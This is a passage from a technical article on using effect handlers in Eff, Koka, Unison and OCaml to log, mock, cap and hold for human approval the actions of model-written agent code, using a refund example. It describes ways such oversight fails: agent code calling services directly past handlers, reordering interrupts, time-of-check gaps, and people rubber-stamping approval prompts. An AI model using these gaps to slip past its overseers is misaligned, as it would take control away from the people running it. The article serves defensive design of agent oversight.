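An example task in the OCaml manual opens a file called `secret.txt` for writing while running under a scheduler's handler, which covers forking, yielding and exchanging messages. The task calls `open_out`, an ordinary library function that doesn't perform an operation, so no handler could have stopped it. OCaml's types don't show the call either.

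Leijen's Koka manual lists a kind, roughly the type of a type, for each effect. Effects that a programmer declares have the kind `(E, V) -> V`, as does `exn`, the effect of raising exceptions. `console` has the kind `X`, which marks effects without handlers. According to gfxmonk's blog post *im excited about koka* (2025), only the runtime can handle `io`. This effect covers input and output, and includes the network and file effects as well as `console`. So a Koka handler can't intercept a call to `println` or a direct network call.

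Unison has the same restriction. The runtime provides a handler only for the `IO` ability, and a programmer can't replace it. For a service that needs input and output, Unison's FAQ recommends declaring a separate ability and writing a handler that translates it into `IO`.

Eff is the exception because, in Bauer and Pretnar's design, reading from standard input and writing to standard output are operations on a predefined channel, so any handler between the call and the top level can intercept them. Eff's home page lists redirecting a program's output as one use of handlers.

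In Koka, Unison and OCaml, then, the overseer has to supply wrapped operations and make agent code use them. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues wrap reading a line in this way. They declare an operation `In_line`, and its handler calls the standard `input_line` and resumes with the result. The equivalent for refunds in Koka is an outermost handler that contains the only call to the payment service:

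```
fun pay-refunds( agent )
  with fun refund(order, cents)
    call-payment-service(order, cents)     // has the effect io
  agent()
```

Agent code could still ignore `refund` and contact the payment service directly through built-in actions, which handlers miss. In Koka and Unison the type checker can prevent that. A program that makes the call itself has `net` or `IO` in its type, and the compiler rejects it if the overseer's list of permitted effects doesn't include that label.

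Koka's effect labels are also more specific than Unison's. An overseer can let Koka code print to the console without letting it use the network, whereas Unison's `IO` covers both. To permit only printing in Unison, the overseer would declare a separate ability for it.

OCaml offers neither protection. The overseer has to keep agent code away from the standard library some other way, such as by compiling the agent code against a restricted set of modules or running it in a sandbox.

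### What handlers cost

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues timed each step of handling an operation, using the prototype that preceded OCaml 5 on an Intel Xeon server. Entering a handler took 23 nanoseconds, mostly to allocate memory for a separate stack. Performing an operation and reaching its clause took 5 nanoseconds, resuming took 11, and returning from the handler took 7. On the same machine, a read from main memory took about 93 nanoseconds.

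A request that reaches its handler clause immediately therefore takes about 16 nanoseconds, and the support program's five requests take about 110 nanoseconds in total, including entering and leaving the handler. If a payment service takes 100 milliseconds to respond, handling one refund request adds less than a millionth of that time. Writing the log entry usually takes far longer than reaching the handler.

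The runtime tries each handler in turn, so the time taken rises in proportion to the number of handlers a request passes. This doesn't matter for an overseer with five or ten policies, but handlers inside tight loops can slow a program a lot. When Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues put a handler around every recursive call in five small programs, without performing any operations, the programs ran about 10 times slower on average.

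Across 54 real OCaml programs that don't use handlers, the prototype was on average about 1% slower than ordinary OCaml, though eight slowed by more than 10%. The compiled code was also 19% larger because functions now have to check whether the stack has room.

The Koka compiler reduces the overhead of handling operations with a technique called evidence passing. It compiles each function that may request operations to take a record of the handlers currently in force, so a request can look up its handler there instead of searching the stack. The program can run a `fun` clause much like an ordinary function call, without capturing a continuation. Evidence passing and Koka's method of managing memory together let the compiler produce plain C code that needs no garbage collector.

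In Leijen's manual, a Koka program that builds a balanced tree runs in 0.626 seconds, and a C++ version runs in 0.667. The Koka program is purely functional, so the comparison reflects memory management and doesn't measure the speed of handlers. Eff is probably the slowest of the four, since Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues list it among the languages that run handlers in an interpreter. An interpreter may still be fast enough for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model or a network.

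### Maturity in 2026

OCaml is by far the most established of the four. By 2021 it had been in continuous use for 25 years, in verification tools, mission-critical systems and networked applications. Its effect handlers are much newer, and OCaml's *Effect* (2026), a reference page dated August 4, still marks the module that provides them as unstable and warns that its interface may change in incompatible ways. An overseer should therefore keep the code that uses the module in one place.

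According to Leijen's September 2024 manual, Koka version 3 is a research language that isn't ready for production use, although the language is stable and the compiler implements the full specification. Koka mainly lacks a package manager and libraries, especially for asynchronous work. These gaps affect the host more than the agent code, which may need little beyond the declared operations. The host has to connect to the payment service, the ticket database and the mail server, and somebody may have to write those connections by hand.

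Unison has a commercial product, Unison Cloud, and the documentation page for Unison's *run* command includes an announcement that customers can create clusters on their own infrastructure. Unison's type system is still developing, and the FAQ describes more than one restriction as current rather than permanent.

Eff remains a research language, and its version 5.1 dates from October 2021.

Because a language model has to write the agent's code, the choice also depends on how well models write each language. If Cloudflare is right that models write code well because they have seen so much of it, they will probably do worse in Koka, Unison and Eff, which have far fewer published programs than Python or even Haskell. In Koka and Unison that would mean more retries after type errors, so the 0.13 retries per run that Zhou and colleagues measured for Haskell may not carry over. An overseer can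 test a model in any of these languages in an afternoon by giving it typical tasks and counting how many of its programs compile.

### Which to choose

| | Eff | Koka | Unison | OCaml 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types list operations | no | yes, by effect | yes, by ability | no |
| Request without a handler | default code or run-time failure | compile error | compile error | run-time exception |
| Resuming several times | yes | yes | yes | no |
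| Handler stays in force after resuming | yes | yes | only if the clause reinstalls it | yes, with deep handlers |
| Handlers can intercept built-in printing | yes | no | no | no |
| Types reveal direct input and output | no | yes | yes | no |
| State in 2026 | research language | research language, few libraries | commercial backing, types still developing | established language, handler interface marked unstable |

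When the overseer doesn't trust the agent's code, the type system matters more than anything else in the table. A handler can only decide on requests that reach it, and the Koka and Unison compilers can reject programs that would act without making a request.

Koka fits the task best as a language. Its effect labels separate printing from network access, its handlers stay in force without being reinstalled, and its keywords show which handler clauses resume. However, it is a research language, and an overseer who picks it has to write more of the host. Unison offers nearly the same guarantees and may be easier to deploy, but it requires more care with forwarding handlers and with its single `IO` label.

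OCaml suits an organisation that already runs OCaml services or needs OCaml libraries, provided that something outside the language blocks agent code from using the standard library. It is also reasonable if the overseer's own staff write the scripts and the aim is to catch mistakes. Eff is useful for testing a policy, including one about printing, on small examples before writing it in one of the other three languages.

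## Writing handlers that log, mock and limit

The support program requests refunds of $40, $600 and $35, then mails the customer once. An overseer can record, fake or cap those refunds without changing the program. The handlers below use the same notation as `small_refunds` and translate almost line by line into Koka, OCaml and Eff. In Unison, each clause also has to reinstall its handler. Unless a trace shows otherwise, the payment service pays every refund that reaches it.

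### Recording each refund

```
handler log_refunds
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        write_log("request", order, cents)
        r = refund(order, cents)
        write_log("answer", order, cents, r)
        k(r)
    return v -> v
```

Only the overseer's handlers use the `write_log` operation, which the host handles by adding a line to a file. Agent code can't forge an entry because its permitted row doesn't include `write_log`.

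When the agent code requests the $40 refund, the clause writes the first entry, forwards the request and waits. The payment service answers "paid", the clause writes that down too, and `k(r)` resumes the agent code with the same answer. The $600 and $35 requests go the same way, which leaves six lines:

```
request   order_a    4000
answer    order_a    4000   paid
request   order_b   60000
answer    order_b   60000   paid
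request   order_c    3500
answer    order_c    3500   paid
```

All $675 has gone out, because a logger prevents nothing.

Logging each refund in two entries, one for the request and one for the answer, is less tidy than writing a single line after the answer, but it captures the cases that most need investigating. If the machine crashes while the payment service is processing the $600 refund, the log ends with a request that has no answer, so somebody knows to look up that order. The log also ends this way if an outer handler abandons the program, because the code that writes the second entry is part of the continuation that the outer handler discards.

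### Answering with an invented result

```
handler mock_refunds
    refund(order, cents; k) -> k("paid")
    return v -> v
```

This clause resumes the agent code with "paid" three times and forwards nothing, so no money moves. The program then requests `send_mail`, which `mock_refunds` doesn't cover, and the customer receives a real mail about $675 in refunds that never happened. A mock therefore needs a clause for every operation that changes something outside the program:

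```
handler dry_run
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        write_log("would refund", order, cents)
        k("paid")
    send_mail(customer, text; k) ->
        write_log("would mail", customer, text)
        k("sent")
    return v -> v
```

In Koka and Unison, the type checker can catch a forgotten clause if the overseer writes a test function that accepts only programs with no operations other than `read_ticket`, `complete` and `write_log` left in their row. In Nomo, the coding agent by Tan and colleagues, the tested part needed three kinds of host service (model, file system and console) without mocks, and only the console with them.

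MetaCPAN's *Claude::Agent::DryRun* documents a similar mock for agents built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The mock intercepts tools that modify files and gives the user's code each tool's name, its input and a preview of the change. A tool that sends mail doesn't modify files, so the module may not intercept it.

### Capping the number of refunds

A limiter has to remember earlier requests. In the handler below, `state` declares a variable that keeps its value from one request to the next:

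```
handler limit_refunds
    state count = 0
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        if count >= 2
        then k("denied")
        else
            count = count + 1
            k(refund(order, cents))
    return v -> v
```

The count is 0 when the $40 request arrives, so the clause raises it to 1 and forwards the request. The $600 request raises it to 2 and also goes through. The count is now at the limit, so the agent code gets "denied" for the $35 request. The rule has allowed the largest of the three refunds and blocked the smallest. To limit money instead, the overseer replaces the count with a running total and tests whether `total + cents` exceeds 10000.

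| Rule | $40 | $600 | $35 | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $100 per refund (`small_refunds`) | paid | refused | paid | $75 |
| At most two refunds | paid | paid | refused | $640 |
| At most $100 in total | paid | refused | paid | $75 |

The rules in the first and last rows give the same results for these three requests, but not if agent code splits the $600 into six refunds of $100. `small_refunds` allows all six, while a limit on the total blocks them all because the $40 refund has already used part of the $100 limit.

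The clause raises the count before it forwards the request. If it waited for the answer, a script that requests refunds in parallel could get all of them past the check while the count was still 0. However, a refund that the payment service declines also uses up part of the allowance. The clause can restore that part when the answer is "declined", but not after a timeout, because the service may have sent the money.

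To limit the rate, the clause stores the times of recent refunds. If there have been too many in the last minute, it waits before forwarding the next one. The agent code then runs more slowly but gets every refund it requests.

### Refusing with a result or abandoning the program

With a limit of two refunds, `limit_refunds` resumes the agent code with "denied" at the $35 request. The program stores that in `r3` and mails the customer a summary of two refunds and one refusal. To abandon the program instead, the overseer replaces `k("denied")` with a plain value:

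```
        then "stopped: refund limit reached"
```

This text becomes the program's result. The $640 has already gone out, and the customer hears nothing. The handler has discarded the continuation along with the first two answers, held in `r1` and `r2`, so only the log still shows which refunds succeeded.

A handler that may abandon the program is also harder to reuse. In ETAS, a handler that may end the program with a text can wrap only programs that return text, whereas one that always resumes can wrap a program with any result type. To refuse the refund and let the script continue, the overseer must use a handler. If the host denies a request, or a rule about the order of requests forbids it, ETAS ends the run with an error.

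The choice matters most when the agent retries. Suppose the model has written a loop around the last refund:

```
r3 = refund(t.order_c, 3500)
while r3 != "paid":
    r3 = refund(t.order_c, 3500)
```

If the handler resumes with "denied", this loop never ends. No money moves, but the log fills up and the mail never goes out. If the handler abandons the program instead, the loop ends, but the model then reads "stopped: refund limit reached" and may write a new script that starts from the top. If the overseer's system installs a fresh `limit_refunds` for each script, the count restarts at 0 and the $40 and $600 refunds go out a second time, bringing the customer's total to $1,280.

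The overseer can store the count outside the handler, for instance in a database under the ticket number, so that a new script doesn't reset it. The handler can also look up each request in the log and, if the same refund has already gone through for this ticket, resume with "paid" without forwarding it. A second script then skips the finished work and continues from where the first one stopped, but a legitimate second refund of the same amount on the same order would also go unpaid. For most agent code, the best default is probably a clause that combines both kinds of refusal, resuming with "denied" a few times and abandoning the program if the requests continue.

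### Changing a request before forwarding it

A clause doesn't have to forward the arguments it received. This handler removes card numbers from outgoing mail:

```
handler mask_cards
    send_mail(customer, text; k) ->
        k(send_mail(customer, remove_card_numbers(text)))
    return v -> v
```

One of Wang's handlers works the same way. It receives requests to schedule a task, wraps each task so that its output is printed only when its turn comes, and forwards the request with the wrapped task in place of the original.

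Changing a refund is riskier. A clause could forward `refund(order, min(cents, 10000))`, which reduces the $600 refund to $100 and leaves the other two alone. The payment service pays $175 in total but returns "paid" each time, so the agent code reports to the customer that $675 was refunded. A handler should change an argument only if the answer is still true of the original request. If an overseer wants to offer $100 in place of $600, the operation's answer must include the amount paid.

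### What a log entry needs

The six lines in the refund log are enough to add up the money, but not to explain a run a month later. An entry for the refused refund could look like this:

```
run 52, request 3, 14:03:22
operation      refund(order_c, 3500)
answer         "denied"
answered by    limit_refunds, version 3
program        ticket-881-script-1
```

The run and request numbers match each answer to its request, even when a program has several requests open at once. The program's text matters because the model may write a different script every time, and a list of refunds is hard to understand without the code that requested them. The version number identifies the rule that was in force.

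Overseers are more likely to leave out "answered by" than any other field. Without it, a "paid" from a mock looks the same as a "paid" from the payment service, so someone who adds up the log could count money that never moved. A logger can't fill in the field, because its clause receives only the answer, so either each handler must write its own entry or the runtime must write it.

In the formal model of ETAS, the runtime records requests, answers from handlers (with the handler's name), host actions, and denials as separate events. In the record, a request is therefore followed by a handler's answer in a dry run and by a host action in a live run. Tan and colleagues prove that a handler can't remove a request from this record.

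A logger placed inside the limiter records everything the agent code requests, while one placed outside records only what the limiter lets through.

### Replaying a recorded run

If the log includes complete answers, a handler can use them to run the program again. Wang does this for calls to a language model, in a Python library with simpler handlers than those above. A `with` statement puts a handler on the runtime's stack. The handler's clauses are ordinary methods without a continuation argument, and whatever a method returns becomes the answer. In one small example, two handlers both cover an operation called `log`:

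```
with LogHandler(), LogDateHandler():
    log("Hello World!")
```

`LogDateHandler` went onto the stack last, so it receives the request first. It prints the date and requests `log` again, and `LogHandler` then prints the message. Methods like these are enough for logging, mocking and limiting. However, a method can abandon a script only by raising a Python exception, which agent code can catch.

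In Wang's main example, a script asks a model for topics in a research area and then for a description of each. A sample run took around 20 seconds with one call at a time, and he estimates about 5 seconds if the descriptions were fetched in parallel. The same script can run sequentially, in parallel, or with a replay handler that answers the model calls from a recorded trace. In slides from October 2025, Wang recommends the replay version for testing and profiling.

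He doesn't give the replay handler's code, but one could look like this:

```
handler replay(trace)
    complete(prompt; k) ->
        if trace has an answer for prompt
        then k(that answer)
        else "stopped: no recorded answer"
    return v -> v
```

Looking up recorded answers by prompt is safer than taking them in order, because parallel calls may arrive in a different order next time. The handler stops at a prompt that has no recorded answer. It could call the model instead, but the run would then mix recorded and new answers.

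An overseer can also replay refunds and mails, for example to find out how a new limit would have affected last week's scripts. The replay is reliable up to the first request that the new limit blocks. After that, the agent code has received a different answer than it did last week, so it may make requests that aren't in the trace.

Wang measured a different benefit, speed. He implemented Tree-of-Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes several next steps, scores them, and continues from the best ones. He applied it to the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. The script ran for four steps, kept the five best candidates at each step, and scored every candidate three times, using the remote model Qwen-Turbo.

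| Numbers | One call at a time | Parallel calls | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 10, 13 | 412.57 s | 36.93 s | 11.17 times |
| 2, 10, 10, 13 | 458.03 s | 34.16 s | 13.41 times |
| 5, 6, 8, 13 | 464.54 s | 35.01 s | 13.27 times |

The paper's text gives an average speed-up of 10.88 times, which is lower than every row of its table. The three rows average 12.6. The gain is large by either figure, and it comes from making the calls in parallel. Wang switched between the two versions by exchanging handlers, without rewriting the search script.

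The study measures speed and modularity, not safety. Wang wrote the scripts himself, and he didn't test whether a handler's log is complete or whether hostile code could get around a handler.

### What a mock run can miss

A mock's answers decide which parts of the program run. Suppose the model adds these lines to the support program:

```
if r2 == "declined":
    refund(t.order_b, 30000)
    refund(t.order_b, 30000)
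```

Under `dry_run` every refund returns "paid", so these lines never run and the log shows three refunds. In the live run the payment service might decline the $600 refund, and the program would then request two refunds of $300 that weren't in the preview. A clean mock run only shows how the program responds to the mock's answers, which may differ from those in the live run.

The overseer can vary the answers. With three possible answers to each refund, the original program has 27 combinations for its three refunds, and a program with ten refunds has 59,049. Testing needs fewer runs if the overseer runs the program once with every refund succeeding, then once for each way a single refund can fail. That takes 7 runs for three refunds and 21 for ten, but it misses behaviour that depends on two failures together.

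Mocks can also contradict other data. If `refund` is fake but `read_ticket` still reads the live database, a program that checks its work will see that the order hasn't been refunded and try again. A better mock records its fake refunds and adds them to the tickets that `read_ticket` returns.

Agents make the problem worse because the model reads the results of one script before it writes the next. In the blog post *in praise of dry run* (Warne, 2026), a developer found a dry-run option very useful for a program that generates reports on command, but thought it a poor fit for programs that wait for messages before they act. An agent that handles one ticket with one script resembles the report program, but one that works through a long exchange with a customer is closer to the programs that wait for messages.

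To narrow the gap, the overseer can save the requests from the mock run and give the live run a handler that refuses any refund not among them. This works for orders and amounts but less well for mail, because a model may word the text differently the second time. The mock run is safe only if the code can't reach the network without going through a handler.

### Previews that change files

A program can preview an action only if it can describe the action without carrying it out. In a 2024 bug report that Tan and colleagues cite, a user of the coding assistant aider wanted to review a patch (a list of proposed changes to files) before any files changed. The option `--show-diffs` displayed the changes but also modified the files. Adding `--dry-run` left the user with no patch. Aider's *Options reference* lists these as separate settings, one under output and the other under git. Aider, at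 least in that version (0.68.0), apparently could not show a change without making it.

The older command-line tool `patch` separates previewing a change from making it. According to GNU's *Predicting what patch will do*, its `--dry-run` option prints the results of applying a patch without changing any files, and the user then runs the command again without the option. `patch` can do this because it receives the whole change as input. An operation such as `apply_patch(patch)` also passes the whole change to its handler, so the handler's clause can display the patch and resume without forwarding the request.

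A dry-run option also has to work in every part of a program that acts. *diff*, a commit message from the source code of the version-control system Git, describes a case where it didn't. An earlier change had applied the dry-run setting to the code that compares two versions of a file, but not to the separate code for newly created and deleted files. The developers restored an older safeguard that discards all the output in one place, in case they had missed other parts. A dry-run handler has the same advantage, because one clause covers every refund request in the agent code.

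The discussion under the aider bug report turned to a workaround in which the tool edits a temporary copy of the repository. Later steps then read files that have actually changed, and the user can throw the copy away. For files, this is more faithful than a mock. Refunds have no such copy unless the payment service offers a test account, and a test account may accept refunds that the real one would decline.

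## Holding an action until a person approves it

A cap can only pay the $600 refund or refuse it, and it has little more than the amount to go on. A person can look at the order and read the complaint first. The handler below pays refunds of up to $100 at once and holds larger ones until somebody decides:

```
handler approve_refunds
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        if cents <= 10000
        then k(refund(order, cents))
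        else
            id = new_id()
            waiting[id] = (order, cents, k)
            show_person(id, order, cents)
            waiting_for(id)
    return v -> finished(v)
```

For the $600 refund, the clause stores the continuation in a table, shows the request to a person and returns `waiting_for(id)`, which becomes the result of the wrapped program. The host can then work on other tickets. An example in OCaml's manual uses the same technique to let two tasks exchange messages. Its handler stores each task's continuation until the other task is ready, then resumes both.

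When the person decides, the host calls a second function, which must be out of the agent code's reach:

```
function answer(id, decision)
    (order, cents, k) = take waiting[id]
    if decision == "approve"
    then k(refund(order, cents))
    else k("denied")
```

`take` reads the entry and deletes it in one step, so a second click on "approve" finds nothing. If the entry stayed in the table, the second click would pay another $600. OCaml's limit of one resumption per continuation wouldn't prevent the second refund, because the program pays it before calling `k` and getting the exception.

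The stored continuation includes `approve_refunds` and any handlers inside it, but not the handlers outside it. The host therefore has to call `answer` inside the same outer handlers as before. If an outer logger is missing, the $600 and $35 refunds go out without a log entry.

### What happens to the $600 refund

The $40 refund has already gone out when the program pauses. The rest depends on the person:

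| Decision | Value of `r2` | Paid out in total | Mail to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | "paid" | $675 | three refunds |
| Denies | "denied" | $75 | two refunds, one refusal |
| Lowers the amount to $300 | "paid", with the amount | $375 | three refunds, one of them smaller |
| Never answers | none | $40 | none |

The third row works only if the operation's answer includes the amount paid. Otherwise, `answer` should treat an edit as a denial and let the agent code make a new request for $300. LangChain, which makes the agent library LangGraph, recommends a new request when a separate system manages approvals, but its documentation also describes letting reviewers edit a tool call before it runs.

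In the last row the customer gets neither the $35 nor an explanation. A time limit fixes this. When it expires, the host calls `answer(id, "deny")`, the program finishes, and a late approval has no effect because the entry is gone. However, the mail then reports a refusal that nobody made, so it's better to declare a separate answer such as "expired".

Even a quick approval delays the $35 refund, which needs no approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that avoids this delay by immediately giving the agent an identifier for the pending approval, so it can do other work. In the support program, the handler would resume the program with "pending". The program would then issue the $35 refund and send a mail that mentions one refund under review, but somebody would have to send a second mail later.

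Resuming the paused program also avoids relying on the model to remember what it was doing. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out none of the 300 actions that the user had denied, but completed only 293 of the 300 that the user had approved. In the other seven, an agent asked again about something already approved, confused two addresses or lost track of an approved exchange. A continuation preserves the unfinished work exactly, although the model can still make such mistakes between scripts.

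### Storing the continuation

An approver may take a weekend to answer. If the host restarts during that time, it loses the in-memory table and the continuation, so the customer has the $40 but doesn't get the mail.

OCaml 5 can't write a continuation to disk, which would be the most direct remedy. Debian's copy of *extern.c*, the OCaml source file that converts values to bytes, accepts functions if the programmer sets a flag, but always rejects a continuation with an error. Even a function is stored as a position in the compiled program, so a different build generally can't read it back.

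Unison looks much more promising. According to its description, programs can serialise arbitrary values, including functions and code, and send them over a network. Unison Cloud depends on this. Unison's handlers receive the continuation as a function, so a program should be able to store it, but the overseer should test this because the description doesn't mention continuations. *Capturing and serializing continuations* demonstrates the idea in another small language. In its example, an exception handler receives the continuation, and the program converts it to bytes and back, then calls it with the value 2.

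A deep handler's continuation contains the handler, so a program that pauses on Friday and resumes on Monday applies Friday's rules to its remaining refunds, even if the rules have since changed. Unison's handlers are shallow, so the host can wrap the stored continuation in the current version of the handler. In any language, a continuation that holds an open file or network connection will probably fail after a restart. The stored continuation also contains customer data and determines what the program does next, so agent code must not be able to read or change it.

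### Replaying a recorded history

A durable workflow engine stores the answers a program has received, rather than the paused program itself. After a restart, it reruns the program up to the point where the program stopped, using the recorded answers as the `replay` handler does.

Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop* describes how to hold an AI agent's tool call for approval. A function that runs before each tool call can return `RequireApproval`, which pauses the workflow until somebody responds. If nobody responds within a time limit, the call is automatically denied. Dapr keeps the pending request in a database, so it survives a restart.

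If the support program restarts while the $600 refund is waiting for approval, it gets the ticket and the "paid" result for the $40 refund from the history, so the payment service receives no second request for $40. The program reaches the $600 request within milliseconds and waits there again.

This works only if the program makes the same requests each time. Dapr therefore requires the function that decides on approval to be deterministic, with no randomness and no outside input or output. Handlers make this condition easier for agent code to meet, because one handler can record every answer, including those from the language model. In Koka and Unison, the type checker can also stop agent code from reading the clock or generating a random number except through that handler.

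Replay also works in OCaml, where the continuation itself can't go to disk. The overseer must rerun the exact script saved in the log.

### Rerunning a step from its start

LangGraph programs consist of steps called nodes. A node pauses for a person by calling `interrupt`, which raises a special exception. The runtime catches it, saves the graph's state and waits. According to LangChain, when the person answers, the node restarts from its first line, and this time `interrupt` returns the answer.

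Suppose the whole support program is one node and the refund function calls `interrupt` for amounts above $100:

```
first run     read ticket, pay $40, stop at $600
              (the person approves)
second run    read ticket, pay $40, pay $600, pay $35, send mail
```

The customer receives $715 instead of $675. If the script had a second large refund, the node would run three times and pay the $40 each time.

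LangChain tells developers to put side effects after the interrupt or in separate nodes. On LangChain's forum, Setu complains in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* that splitting a node in two feels like ceremony forced by the runtime. Splitting the node may not be possible when a model writes the script, because nobody knows beforehand which refund will need approval. LangChain also recommends an approach closer to replay, in which developers wrap each side effect in a "task" and a resumed run retrieves the task's recorded result.

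LangGraph also matches answers to interrupts by position. If a node requests two approvals and skips the first on the rerun because a ticket has changed, the second request receives the answer meant for the first. A person who approved a $150 refund could therefore release a $600 refund. LangChain warns developers not to skip or reorder interrupts, but agent code may do so anyway.

An idempotency key, a unique label that the caller sends with a request, prevents the double payment. If the payment service has already processed a request with that label, it returns the earlier answer without paying again. The refund handler could send the key `run-52-refund-1` with the $40 refund. The second run would then send the same key and receive "paid" without triggering another refund.

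The handler has to build the key from something that stays the same on a rerun, which rules out a random number. The order and amount aren't enough on their own, because two legitimate refunds may share them. If the script changes, `run-52-refund-1` might refer to a different refund, so the handler should store the arguments with the key and stop if they differ on a rerun.

All three remedies need these keys, because the host can crash after the payment service has paid but before saving the answer. Mail servers often don't support such keys, so for mail the overseer has to choose between risking sending a message twice and risking not sending it.

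Replay with idempotency keys is probably the best choice for most overseers, because it works in all four languages and uses answers that a good log already contains. Storing continuations may be simpler in Unison.

### What can change between approval and payment

While the $600 request waits, a colleague may refund the same order by hand. The approval was right when the person gave it, but paying now would refund the order twice. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

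*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of such gaps in language-model agents. It examined 66 tasks adapted from AgentDojo and found that in 56 of them, a later tool call relied on data that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. In the Slack tasks, the two calls were 1.70 seconds apart on average, and merging them into one tool reduced this to 0.07 seconds. All the study's defences together reduced the share of runs containing a gap only from 12% to 8%. The agents made their own checks in these tests, with no human approver. Waiting for a person's approval can lengthen the gap from seconds to days.

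*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only one other paper on the problem, which was about browser agents. Several later papers deal with approvals directly.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) ties each approval to one exact call, so an agent can't get a report approved and then send an edited version. The monitor uses up the approval before the tool runs, so the agent can't use it to send the report again, even if the first attempt failed. `approve_refunds` has much the same property without extra work, because the table entry holds the order, the amount and the continuation of a single request, and `take` removes it after one use.

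Approving an action's exact arguments doesn't help if the order itself changes afterwards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an invoice whose vendor is put on a blocklist after approval. Their system, EffectMatch, also ties an approval to the state of the data at the time of approval, an expiry date and a single execution. For systems in which a language model approves actions, *Approved Too Late* (2026) estimates how long each approval stays valid and applies a fallback once that time has passed.

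For refunds, the handler can store what the person saw, such as the order's status and the amount already refunded. `answer` then reads both again before paying and shows the person the request again if either has changed. It should compare only facts that matter to the decision, so that a new delivery address doesn't trigger another prompt. A colleague could still refund the order between this second check and the payment. Only the payment service can prevent this, for instance by rejecting any refund larger than the unrefunded part of the order.

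EffectMatch also checks what an action did. In the invoice example, a database rule adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch makes the change inside a transaction, so the database can still undo it, and compares the result with the approved change. Because the notification wasn't part of that change, EffectMatch cancels both writes. On 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct run to finish and blocked every incorrect change that Zhang and colleagues introduced. A refund handler can't do this check because it receives the payment service's response but has no access to its database.

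### How people answer approval prompts

Holding an action for approval prevents harm only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't show how often people mistakenly approve a dangerous one.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews the commands instead, blocked 937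 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers weren't risking their own files, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Shell commands are also harder to judge than "Refund $600 on order 2207". Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% is a good reason to show people few prompts. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

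*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems with approval prompts and finds that most of them instead prompt for every command or call. With that approach, the support program would produce at least five prompts per ticket, most of them with an obvious answer, while `approve_refunds` produces one.

An operation should require approval if it is hard to undo, comes up rarely, and depends on something a person can judge better than a rule can. Large refunds and mail to a journalist or lawyer qualify, but reading a ticket or refunding $35 does not. The handler should refuse, without asking, any action that nobody should approve, such as a refund larger than the order.

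The approval prompt also has to show relevant earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a harmless-looking action can complete a forbidden sequence, and that a prompt showing only the pending action hides this. A reviewer who would otherwise approve a $150 refund might reject it if the same customer has already received four of them this week. The handler should take that history from its own log, because the agent's account of its actions may be wrong.

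Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with plans more often than with commands, so the comparison is only weak evidence for asking people to approve a whole sequence of actions at once.

Overseers can test their own approvers the way Anthropic did. Every few weeks, the handler shows a request that approvers should obviously reject, such as a $900 refund on a $60 order, and issues no refund even if they approve it. If people approve many of these requests, the overseer should raise the threshold for requiring approval or replace some prompts with fixed limits.

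## Ordering handlers and keeping agent code from answering its own requests

An overseer who wants a log, a limit and an approval step has to nest three handlers around the agent code. The innermost handler receives each request first, so the order of the handlers can change how much money the agent spends.

### At most two refunds, and one refusal

Suppose `limit_refunds` allows two refunds and `approve_refunds` holds anything above $100 for a person. The support program requests $40, $600 and $35 as usual, and the person denies the $600. The handlers can nest either way:

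```
limiter inside                       limiter outside

with approve_refunds handle          with limit_refunds handle
    with limit_refunds handle            with approve_refunds handle
        support program                      support program
```

| Request | Limiter inside | Limiter outside |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | paid, count rises to 1 | paid, count rises to 1 |
| $600 | count rises to 2, then the person denies it | the person denies it, count stays at 1 |
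| $35 | the limiter refuses it | paid, count rises to 2 |
| Paid out | $40 | $75 |

The inner limiter counts every refund the program requests, including the one the person denies, while the outer limiter counts only refunds on their way to the payment service. Most overseers probably mean the outer limiter's count when they say "two refunds".

The outer position has drawbacks, though. If the program requests the $600 last, the limiter may refuse it after a person has approved it, because the $40 and the $35 have used up the limit. The count can also get lost while the program waits. `approve_refunds` returns `waiting_for(id)` as the result of everything inside it, so the outer limiter then finishes. If the host later calls `answer` inside a new `limit_refunds`, the count restarts at 0. If a person then approves the $600, all $675 goes out, although the limit should have stopped the $35.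 An inner limiter keeps its count because it is part of the stored continuation.

A small change to the limiter makes the inner position work:

```
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        if count >= 2
        then k("denied")
        else
            count = count + 1
            r = refund(order, cents)
            if r == "denied" or r == "declined"
            then count = count - 1
            k(r)
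```

When the person denies the $600 refund, the clause releases the slot it had reserved, so the $35 refund goes through and the total is $75. The person doesn't have to review refunds that the limit would block.

Handlers can affect each other even if they cover different operations. In an example from *Eff Directly in OCaml* (2018), a program chooses between the letters "a" and "b", prints its choice and then fails. The inner handler responds to the failure by printing an exclamation mark. The outer handler resumes the choice twice, first with "b" and then with "a", so the output is `b!a!`. If the handlers are swapped, the output is only `b!`, because the failure handler is now outside and abandons everything within it, including the pending attempt with "a". Bauer and Pretnar pose a similar puzzle, in which swapping two handlers that each try both answers to a yes-or-no choice produces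 a list of four lists.

### A log on each side

The overseer can install `log_refunds` twice, once next to the agent code and once next to the payment service. With the original limiter inside the approval handler, the answers in the two logs are:

```
inner log                        outer log
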